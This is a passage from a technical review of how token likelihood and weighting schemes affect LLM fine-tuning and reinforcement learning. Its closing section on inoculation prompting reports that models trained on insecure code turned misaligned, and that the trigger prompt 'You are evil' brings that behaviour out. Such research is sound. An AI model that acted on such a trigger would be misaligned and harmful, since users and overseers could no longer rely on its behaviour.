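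The results only partly fit the explanation. In mathematics and Countdown, damping did much worse with 16 updates than with 2, while high-entropy training held steady or improved. But damping should have beaten high-entropy training with 2 updates, and it did worse on both tasks. On HiTab, damping did better with either number of updates. In mathematics and Countdown, both remedies also did worse than DAPO, which uses all tokens.

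The two settings differed in the number of prompts per update as well as the number of updates. Each update used 16 prompts in the 16-update runs and 64 in the others, so the gradients in the 16-update runs were probably noisier.

ACPO did best or tied for best in every row. Much of its advantage on Countdown may come from wider limits. With a fixed upper limit equal to the widest one ACPO had used, DAPO's accuracy rose to 74.7% and 75.9%, closing more than half of the gap with ACPO in both settings. The paper reports that most of ACPO's gains in mathematics were statistically significant, but its tests probably don't account for differences between training runs, because their sample sizes match the number of answers per problem. All the models came from the Qwen2.5 family.

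ACPO also has the drawback that its limits loosen as the policy moves away from the one that generated the samples, so it allows the largest changes when the samples are most out of date.

### Choosing tokens by their estimated gradient

Entropy alone ignores the advantage, which can differ greatly between answers. Lv, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *GMTS*, therefore rank tokens by

entropy × |ρ · A|,

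with a value of zero for clipped tokens, and train on the top 20%. They use entropy because computing the gradient of every token separately would take too long. They show that entropy and the length of the logit score shrink at similar rates as the sampled token's probability approaches 1.

The approximation fails when the model is nearly certain of the next token but an unlikely one is sampled. In the example with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the unlikely token's score has length 1.40, close to the largest possible value, but the token ranks low because the entropy is only 0.056. Gradient Magnitude-based Token Selection therefore tends to leave out some of the tokens with the largest gradients.

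Including the advantage in the ranking also concentrates training on rare successes and, on prompts that the model almost always solves, on rare failures. If one answer in sixteen is correct, its advantage is 15 times as large in magnitude as that of each wrong answer, so its tokens rank far above theirs at equal entropy.

The table gives average accuracy in percent on mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Base method | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy | Top 20% by GMTS |
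|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GRPO | 38.8 | 39.6 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DAPO | 41.1 | 40.0 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO | 49.5 | 46.4 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | DAPO | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.1 |

GMTS did better than entropy selection in every row and in all eight comparisons on programming and common-sense questions. Its advantage over training on all tokens was often less than one percentage point, and Lv and colleagues used only one random seed.

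These runs are also relevant to the claim that high-entropy training works because clipping removes unstable tokens. The Qwen2.5-Math models had one update per batch, so clipping had no effect, and entropy selection helped in two of four cases. The programming models had 16 updates per batch, yet entropy selection helped in only one of four, by 0.1 points. For models of this size, whether entropy selection works does not seem to depend on the number of updates per batch.

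### What the optimizer removes

Most training procedures sum the gradients of all tokens in a batch and then rescale the total. Gradient-norm clipping, which is unrelated to clipping importance ratios, scales down the total if its norm exceeds a set threshold. It multiplies every token's contribution by the same factor, so a token that supplied nine-tenths of the gradient still does.

Adam rescales each parameter separately. Its step for one parameter is approximately

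η · m / √v,

where m is a running average of that parameter's gradient and v is a running average of its square. If every gradient becomes ten times as large and stays that way, m and √v both become ten times as large and the step stays the same. Adam therefore removes lasting differences in overall scale. A single batch with unusually large gradients still causes a larger step, because v takes time to adjust.

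Adam leaves each token's share of a given parameter's gradient unchanged, but it can change the relative sizes of the updates to different parameters. If unlikely tokens mostly affect parameters whose gradients are usually large, Adam reduces those tokens' influence on the model.

Multiplying all advantages by the same number should therefore make little difference in the long run. Advantage Reweighting still has an effect because it makes unlikely tokens contribute less to the update relative to likely ones in the same batch.

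Adam also partly compensates for the short gradients on hard prompts if all the prompts are about equally hard. In the example with one correct output, where wrong outputs produce no update, the average update has length p(1−p) and a single sample's update has a root-mean-square length of (1−p)√p. Adam roughly divides the first by the second, which gives √p. Steps would then be about a seventh as large when training only on prompts with p = 0.01 as when training only on prompts with p = 0.5, compared with 1/25 without the rescaling.

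Adam cannot correct the imbalance when both kinds of prompt are in the same batch. The harder prompt's average gradient is still 1/25 as long as the easier prompt's under the plain policy gradient, and about 1/13 as long under GRPO with groups of 16.

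## Experiments that train on likely and unlikely answers

First-order calculations predict the effect of one update. Researchers have to train and test models to find out whether likely answers make better training data over thousands of updates. Some have compared models trained on different answers to the same problems. Others have kept the answers fixed and changed how much weight their unlikely tokens get in training.

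### Self-explanations and expert solutions

Zhou and colleagues compared expert solutions with a model's self-explanations, to which the model assigns much higher probability. Their method, ExPO, includes the correct final answer in the prompt when the model writes an explanation. It then removes the answer from the prompt and treats the explanation as a correct output during training.

One set of experiments trained two models with DPO. The preferred answer was either a self-explanation or an expert solution, and the rejected answer was one the model had generated without help. In the offline version, the original model generated all its texts before training began, while in the online version the current model periodically generated new ones. The table gives pass@4 in percent on MATH and GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems.

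| Model and test | Offline, self-explanations | Offline, expert solutions | Online, self-explanations | Online, expert solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, MATH | 45.7 | 38.7 | 50.2 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 54.3 | 43.7 | 60.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 71.2 | 63.7 | 81.5 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 80.1 | 69.6 | 85.4 | 76.3 |

Self-explanations did better than expert solutions in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was LLaMA's online training on MATH, where expert solutions did better by 3.4 points. The paper's caption nonetheless describes the advantage of self-explanations as consistent.

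In this exception, the expert solutions come from a dataset and stay the same during online training, so only the rejected answers can change. LLaMA's score with expert solutions still rose from 38.7% offline to 53.6% online. Using up-to-date rejected answers may therefore matter as much as using likely preferred ones.

Zhou and colleagues also noticed that DPO's loss fell close to zero with expert solutions while accuracy barely improved. They attribute this to the low initial log-probability of those solutions. But DPO measures each answer's log-probability relative to a reference model, usually the model before training, so the low starting value cancels. A more plausible cause is how quickly the log-probability changes. The gradient of an unlikely token's log-probability is large, so a few updates can raise an expert solution's log-probability by a large amount. DPO weights each sample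 in proportion to σ(−βm), where β is a positive constant and m is how much log-probability the preferred answer has gained relative to the rejected one, so the weight shrinks as m grows.

With β = 0.1, a gain of 50 reduces σ(−βm) from 0.5 to 0.0067. A 200-token preferred answer gains that much if the probability of each token rises by 28%. A model could do this by learning the experts' style, and DPO would then nearly stop training on the pair before the model had learned any mathematics from it.

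For the hardest problems, Zhou and colleagues added to GRPO a supervised term that raises the log-probability of either a self-explanation or an expert solution. The next table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B by difficulty level. The trained models had four attempts at each problem and the original model had 128.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
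| GRPO with self-explanations | 96% | 91% | 86% | 76% | 23% |
| GRPO with expert solutions | 95% | 89% | 83% | 65% | 12% |
| Plain GRPO | 91% | 84% | 77% | 39% | 2% |
| Original model, 128 attempts | 97% | 93% | 80% | 42% | 9% |

Over the whole test set, self-explanations beat expert solutions by 6.8 points, and levels 4 and 5 account for 5.6 of those points. Self-explanations also won by 3.4 to 10.7 points in five other models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

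### What else differs between the two kinds of solution

These results fit the claim that likely answers make better training data, but the texts differ in more than likelihood. In one of the paper's examples, the problem is to compute 9!/8!. The expert solution writes out both products and cancels them in a single line. The self-explanation defines a factorial, states that 9! = 9 × 8!, and then cancels. It is longer, more detailed, and in the model's own phrasing. A small model might learn more from the extra steps even if it assigned both texts the same likelihood.

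Zhou and colleagues gave the supervised term a coefficient of 0.04, which they chose by testing several values with self-explanations. Expert solutions contain more unlikely tokens than self-explanations, so the same coefficient probably produces larger updates, and a smaller one might have worked better for them.

Better reasoning is a less convincing explanation. One self-explanation in the paper, for a problem about six two-sided cards, reaches the correct answer of 4/5 even though it gives the cards in the box six sides in total instead of twelve.

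A related experiment suggests why such mistakes survive. Li, Hong and Lan (2026), in *Localizing Credit at the Divergence*, measured how information in the prompt changes the probabilities that Qwen3-8B assigns to the tokens of answers it has already written. With a worked solution in the prompt, a token's log-probability changed on average by 0.90 on one dataset and 0.53 on another. With only the final answer, the change was 0.089 on MATH problems with numerical answers and 0.039 on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

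They also prove that the total information a final answer provides about the tokens of a solution cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of possible answers. For an exam with about 1,000 possible answers, the limit is 6.9 nats, spread over about 500 tokens.

Knowing the answer changes little of what the model would write, which helps explain why self-explanations are likely under the model. It also suggests that some self-explanations repeat the model's usual mistakes and then state the correct result. However, Li, Hong and Lan scored existing answers and did not ask the model to write new explanations, which could differ more. Zhou and colleagues prove that self-explanations lead to the right answer more often on average than ordinary attempts, but the proof assumes that a model with the answer in its prompt follows Bayes' rule exactly.

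In a cleaner test, the model would write many self-explanations for each problem. Researchers would match these for length and correctness, then train one copy of the model on the more likely half and another on the less likely half.

### Multiplying supervised updates by token probability

Researchers can also keep the expert's text and change the weight of each token. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, start by writing supervised learning as a policy gradient. If y* is the expert's solution, the supervised update s(y*) equals

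Σ π(y|x) · [1/π(y|x)] · r(y) · s(y),

where r(y) is 1 for y* and 0 for every other output. Supervised learning is therefore a policy gradient that rewards only an exact copy of the expert's text and gives it a weight of 1/π. They argue that this weight makes updates on unlikely text excessively large and harms generalization.

The weight 1/π(y|x) cancels the factor π(y|x), leaving the plain score, which is bounded for each token at the logits. Unlikely tokens still contribute more than likely ones. Dynamic Fine-Tuning, the proposed remedy, multiplies each token's update by the token's probability. The update is then π times the score, which is the gradient of π, so training maximizes each token's probability instead of its logarithm.

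They trained five models on 100,000 solutions from NuminaMath, a collection of mathematics problems, and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks. Dynamic Fine-Tuning did better than ordinary supervised training with every model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary training raised accuracy from 21.3% to 23.6%, and Dynamic Fine-Tuning raised it to 37.2%. On olympiad problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter version's accuracy fell from 15.9% to 12.6% with ordinary training but rose to 27.1% with Dynamic Fine-Tuning.

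Weighting by the probability of the whole solution left the smaller model at 15.8%, about the same as before training, while weighting each token by its own probability reached 31.6%. The probabilities of whole solutions were so small and uneven that they gave almost no usable signal. Replacing them with the geometric mean of the token probabilities gave 17.2%, slightly less than ordinary supervised training. These results are further evidence that the likelihood of a complete answer is a poor guide to how much weight it should get.

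Another experiment with the smaller model used a different source of data. The untrained model answered each of the 100,000 questions four times, and a program kept about 140,000 correct answers. With the earlier runs, this makes four combinations of data and method.

| Training data | Ordinary supervised training | Dynamic Fine-Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath solutions | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| The model's own correct answers | 24.0% | 35.4% |

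Training on the model's own answers instead of the NuminaMath solutions raised the score by 6.0 points with the ordinary method and 3.9 with Dynamic Fine-Tuning. This agrees with the results of Zhou and colleagues, but again the two sets of answers differed in more than likelihood. The model's own answers were more numerous, had passed an automatic check, and covered only questions the model could already solve.

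Changing the token weights had a larger effect than changing the data, adding 13.6 points with NuminaMath and 11.5 with the model's own answers. If Dynamic Fine-Tuning helped mainly by reducing the influence of unfamiliar expert tokens, it should have helped much less on text the model had written.

A second effect could explain the gain on the model's own answers. Suppose a model samples a token from its own probabilities and trains on it without any reward. The average ordinary update is zero, because the probability-weighted scores cancel. If the token's probability multiplies the update, the average change in the logit of token k is instead

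pₖ(pₖ − Σp²).

For the words "yes", "no" and "perhaps", with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the changes are +0.112, −0.068 and −0.044. Tokens with a probability above Σp² (0.54 here) gain and the others lose, so the distribution becomes more concentrated even though the data contain no new information. Wu, Zhou and colleagues observed a similar pattern after training on NuminaMath, with more tokens having very high or very low probabilities.

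The tests sampled answers at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At that setting, a model with more concentrated probabilities makes fewer random mistakes, so it could score higher without having learned any mathematics. Testing every model at a low temperature would show how much of the gain remains.

### When damping unlikely tokens hurts

Dynamic Fine-Tuning can fail when a model has to learn new facts. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, ordinary supervised training raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning lowered it to 30.1%. Wu, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the method reinforces answers to which the model already assigns high probability.

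Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, examined when this happens. They use a family of training losses,

(1 − p^α)/α,

where p is the probability of the correct token. The loss becomes −log p, the ordinary supervised loss, as α approaches 0, and it has the same gradient as Dynamic Fine-Tuning at α = 1. Each update raises the correct token's logit in proportion to p^α(1 − p). This is largest at p = α/(1 + α), so α = 1 emphasizes tokens near a probability of one half and α = 10 emphasizes those near 0.91.

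They repeated the comparison on NuminaMath and added a version of the ordinary loss that ignores tokens with probability below 0.2. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Ordinary loss | α = 1 | Ordinary loss without tokens below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6.49 | 10.56 | 10.33 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11.10 | 19.11 | 18.65 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.00 | 32.75 | 32.04 |
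| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.67 | 36.51 | 38.16 |

Ignoring the least likely tokens helped almost as much as weighting every token by its probability. This suggests that on mathematics, the harm in ordinary training comes mostly from tokens with probability below 0.2.

The two losses performed about equally on medical questions, and the ordinary loss did better on puzzles about words drawn in large letters made of text characters. Before training, the average probability of a token in the correct solutions was about 0.8 in mathematics, 0.5 in medicine and 0.01 in the puzzles. These tasks differ in much more than likelihood, but Li, Qiu and colleagues also compared models of different strengths on mathematics alone, and found that the advantage of α = 1 grew as the models got stronger.

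The two-output example predicts this reversal. Raising p from 0.01 to ½ took 2.8 units of time with the ordinary loss, which follows the gradient of log p, and 54 with Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which follows the gradient of p. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 takes 2.9 and 3.4 units, respectively. Damping therefore slows learning only slightly where the model already assigns the right token a high probability, but nearly stops it where that probability is low.

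An unlikely token in a solution to a familiar task is often just a different way of phrasing something the model could already express, but when the task is unfamiliar, most of what the model needs to learn is in the unlikely tokens. A token's probability alone is not enough to tell whether the token is a rephrasing or something the model needs to learn.

*GFT* (2026) proposes a compromise that multiplies a token's update by its probability π only if π is below a threshold, and leaves other tokens at full weight. This does not remove the difficulty, because it still shrinks the updates for the tokens that matter most on unfamiliar tasks.

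### Expert solutions in reinforcement learning

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* that giving more weight to unlikely expert tokens improved training. Their method, LUFFY, adds one solution by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, to each group of seven answers sampled from the model being trained. All eight share a baseline, so if k of the model's seven answers are correct, the expert solution has an advantage of (7 − k)/8. It therefore influences training less as the model learns to solve the problem.

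The expert solution is off-policy, so LUFFY multiplies each token's update by an importance ratio. The denominator should be the token's probability under DeepSeek-R1, but Yan and colleagues set it to 1, partly because the two models divide text into tokens differently. The ratio is then π, the token's probability under the model being trained, which is also the weight in Dynamic Fine-Tuning. With this weight, the model quickly learned the expert tokens that were already likely but learned little from the others, and the entropy of its answers collapsed.

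To correct this, LUFFY replaces the ratio π in the objective with π/(π + 0.1), which changes the weight on the score to 0.1π/(π + 0.1)². The table shows how much each weighting raises the logit of an expert token, leaving out the learning rate and the advantage.

| Token probability | Ordinary supervised loss | Weight π | LUFFY's corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
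| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.069 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

The ordinary loss puts the most emphasis on the least likely tokens, and the weight π puts it on tokens with a probability near one half. LUFFY's weight peaks at a probability near 0.08, so it emphasizes tokens that are unlikely but not extremely so, and still damps tokens with a probability of 0.001. Yan and colleagues tried five values of the constant between 0.05 and 0.5 and found that 0.1 worked best. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) also settled on 0.1 when it reran LUFFY as a baseline.

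The experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 45,000 problems and averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. Training only on the model's own answers gave 45.5%. Mixing in expert solutions with the weight π gave 44.4%, and the corrected weight raised this to 47.8%. Removing clipping from the model's own answers as well brought it to 50.1%.

The 44.4% and 47.8% results used the same expert solutions, so differences in length, style or detail between texts cannot explain the gap. The comparison tests how much weight unlikely tokens should get, but not whether likely solutions are better training data.

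The result seems to conflict with Dynamic Fine-Tuning, where weighting by π improved results. But Wu, Zhou and colleagues compared π with full weight on every token, while Yan and colleagues compared it with an intermediate weighting. In another run, Yan and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with an ordinary supervised loss on the expert solutions, which gives every token full weight, and reached only 40.1%. Full weight therefore did worst, π did better, and the intermediate weighting did best. However, the supervised run differed in more than its token weights, because its supervised loss stayed at full strength after the model had learned to solve a problem.

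When Yan and colleagues applied the correction to training on the model's own answers, accuracy fell from 45.5% to 42.0%. For these answers, the importance ratio starts at 1 for every token. If Yan and colleagues applied the function to this ratio, as their objective suggests, it would initially multiply every update by 0.083. The entropy bonus in their objective would then count 12 times as much relative to the reward. This imbalance could explain the loss of accuracy, so the result doesn't establish that unlikely tokens deserve extra weight only in expert solutions.

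LUFFY helped most where the model had few successes of its own. On a set of harder problems, LLaMA-3.1-8B's rewards fell to zero when it trained only on its own answers, but rose steadily with LUFFY. On these problems, the model learned more from unlikely expert solutions than from its own likely answers, which were all wrong. Yan and colleagues did not try self-explanations, which would have provided likely answers that at least reach the correct result.

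### How far each kind of data moves a model

Likely training data may also change the model less and so might preserve more of its other abilities. At the token level, the change is smaller because likely tokens have shorter scores. Suppose two solutions have 500 tokens each, and every token has probability 0.95 in the first and 0.8 in the second. If the tokens' scores are perpendicular and each has length 1 − π, the two solutions have scores of length 1.1 and 4.5.

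A similar result holds for whole policies. Li, Hong and Lan define the success-conditioned policy π⁺, which is the model's own distribution restricted to correct answers. For a correct answer, π⁺(y|x) = π(y|x)/J. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖π) is the average of log(q/π) over outputs from q, and it measures how far a policy q is from π. If q gives only correct answers, substituting Jπ⁺ for π leads to

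KL(q‖π) = KL(q‖π⁺) + log(1/J).

The first term is never negative and is zero only when q is π⁺. So π⁺, which reproduces the model's own correct answers in their existing proportions, is the closest policy to the current model by this measure among all those that always answer correctly. At a success rate of 2%, π⁺ is 3.9 nats from the current model. By comparison, a policy that imitates an expert is 50 nats away after 500 tokens if the expert's choice of tokens diverges from the model's by an average of 0.1 nats per token.

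Yan and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They tested their mathematics models on three other benchmarks of science and general reasoning. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on own answers | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| Supervised training on expert solutions | 44.1 | 47.5 |
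| Supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |

Supervised training on expert solutions did almost as well as reinforcement learning in mathematics but about 10 points worse in other subjects. It also changed the model's writing more. On 1,000 new problems, the BLEU similarity between the model's solutions and DeepSeek-R1's was 57.5 after supervised training and 8.8 after reinforcement learning on the model's own answers.

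This is weak evidence about forgetting, because every trained model did much better in other subjects than the original model, which may have been bad at following the tests' instructions. It is also weak evidence about likelihood, because the supervised runs used a learning rate 50 times as high and would probably have changed the parameters more with any data. LUFFY's result is a further complication, because its model came to write much like DeepSeek-R1, with a BLEU score of 44.8, yet did as well in other subjects as the model trained only on its own answers.

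### Making the same answer more likely with a prompt

A developer can vary an answer's likelihood without changing the answer by changing the prompt. Inoculation prompting does this to stop a model from learning an unwanted trait in its training data. During training, the prompt includes an instruction to show that trait. The developer removes the instruction afterwards.

*Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025) tested the idea on harmless traits, using 3,372 instructions split between training and evaluation. In one case, training encouraged playful, brief answers. When the training prompt asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as with a neutral prompt, but hardly any briefer. The more strongly a prompt brought out a trait before training, the less of that trait the model tended to learn.

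The paper explains this by the level of the trait, and in a simple model the explanation is equivalent to one based on likelihood. Suppose a single choice between two options decides whether an answer has the trait. A fraction T of the training answers have it, and the model chooses it with probability p under the training prompt. In supervised training, an answer with the trait raises that option's logit by 1 − p, and an answer without it lowers the logit by p. The average change is

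T(1 − p) − (1 − T)p = T − p.

If 90% of the answers have the trait and the model would show it with probability p = 0.05, the average change is +0.85. If the prompt raises p to 0.85, the change falls to +0.05. At p = 0.95 it is −0.05, so training reduces the trait. The paper reports such a reversal and calls it overinoculation. Making an answer more likely is useful here because the model learns less from it, which fits the finding that likely tokens have short scores.

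The model may also learn to show the trait only when a prompt asks for it, so a smaller update is not the whole explanation. Another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), subtitled *Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time*, reports evidence of this from models trained on insecure computer code. Such training can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. When the training prompt described the model as malicious and evil, this behaviour did not appear under ordinary prompts. But the prompt "You are evil" easily brought it out, and "You write insecure code" did so to a lesser degree.

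Inoculation prompting therefore keeps the length, style and detail of the answers constant, but changes both their likelihood and the context the model associates with them. A useful control would be an equally distinctive training prompt that does not bring out the trait. The model could still associate the trait with that prompt, but the answers would remain as unlikely as they were without the inoculation prompt.
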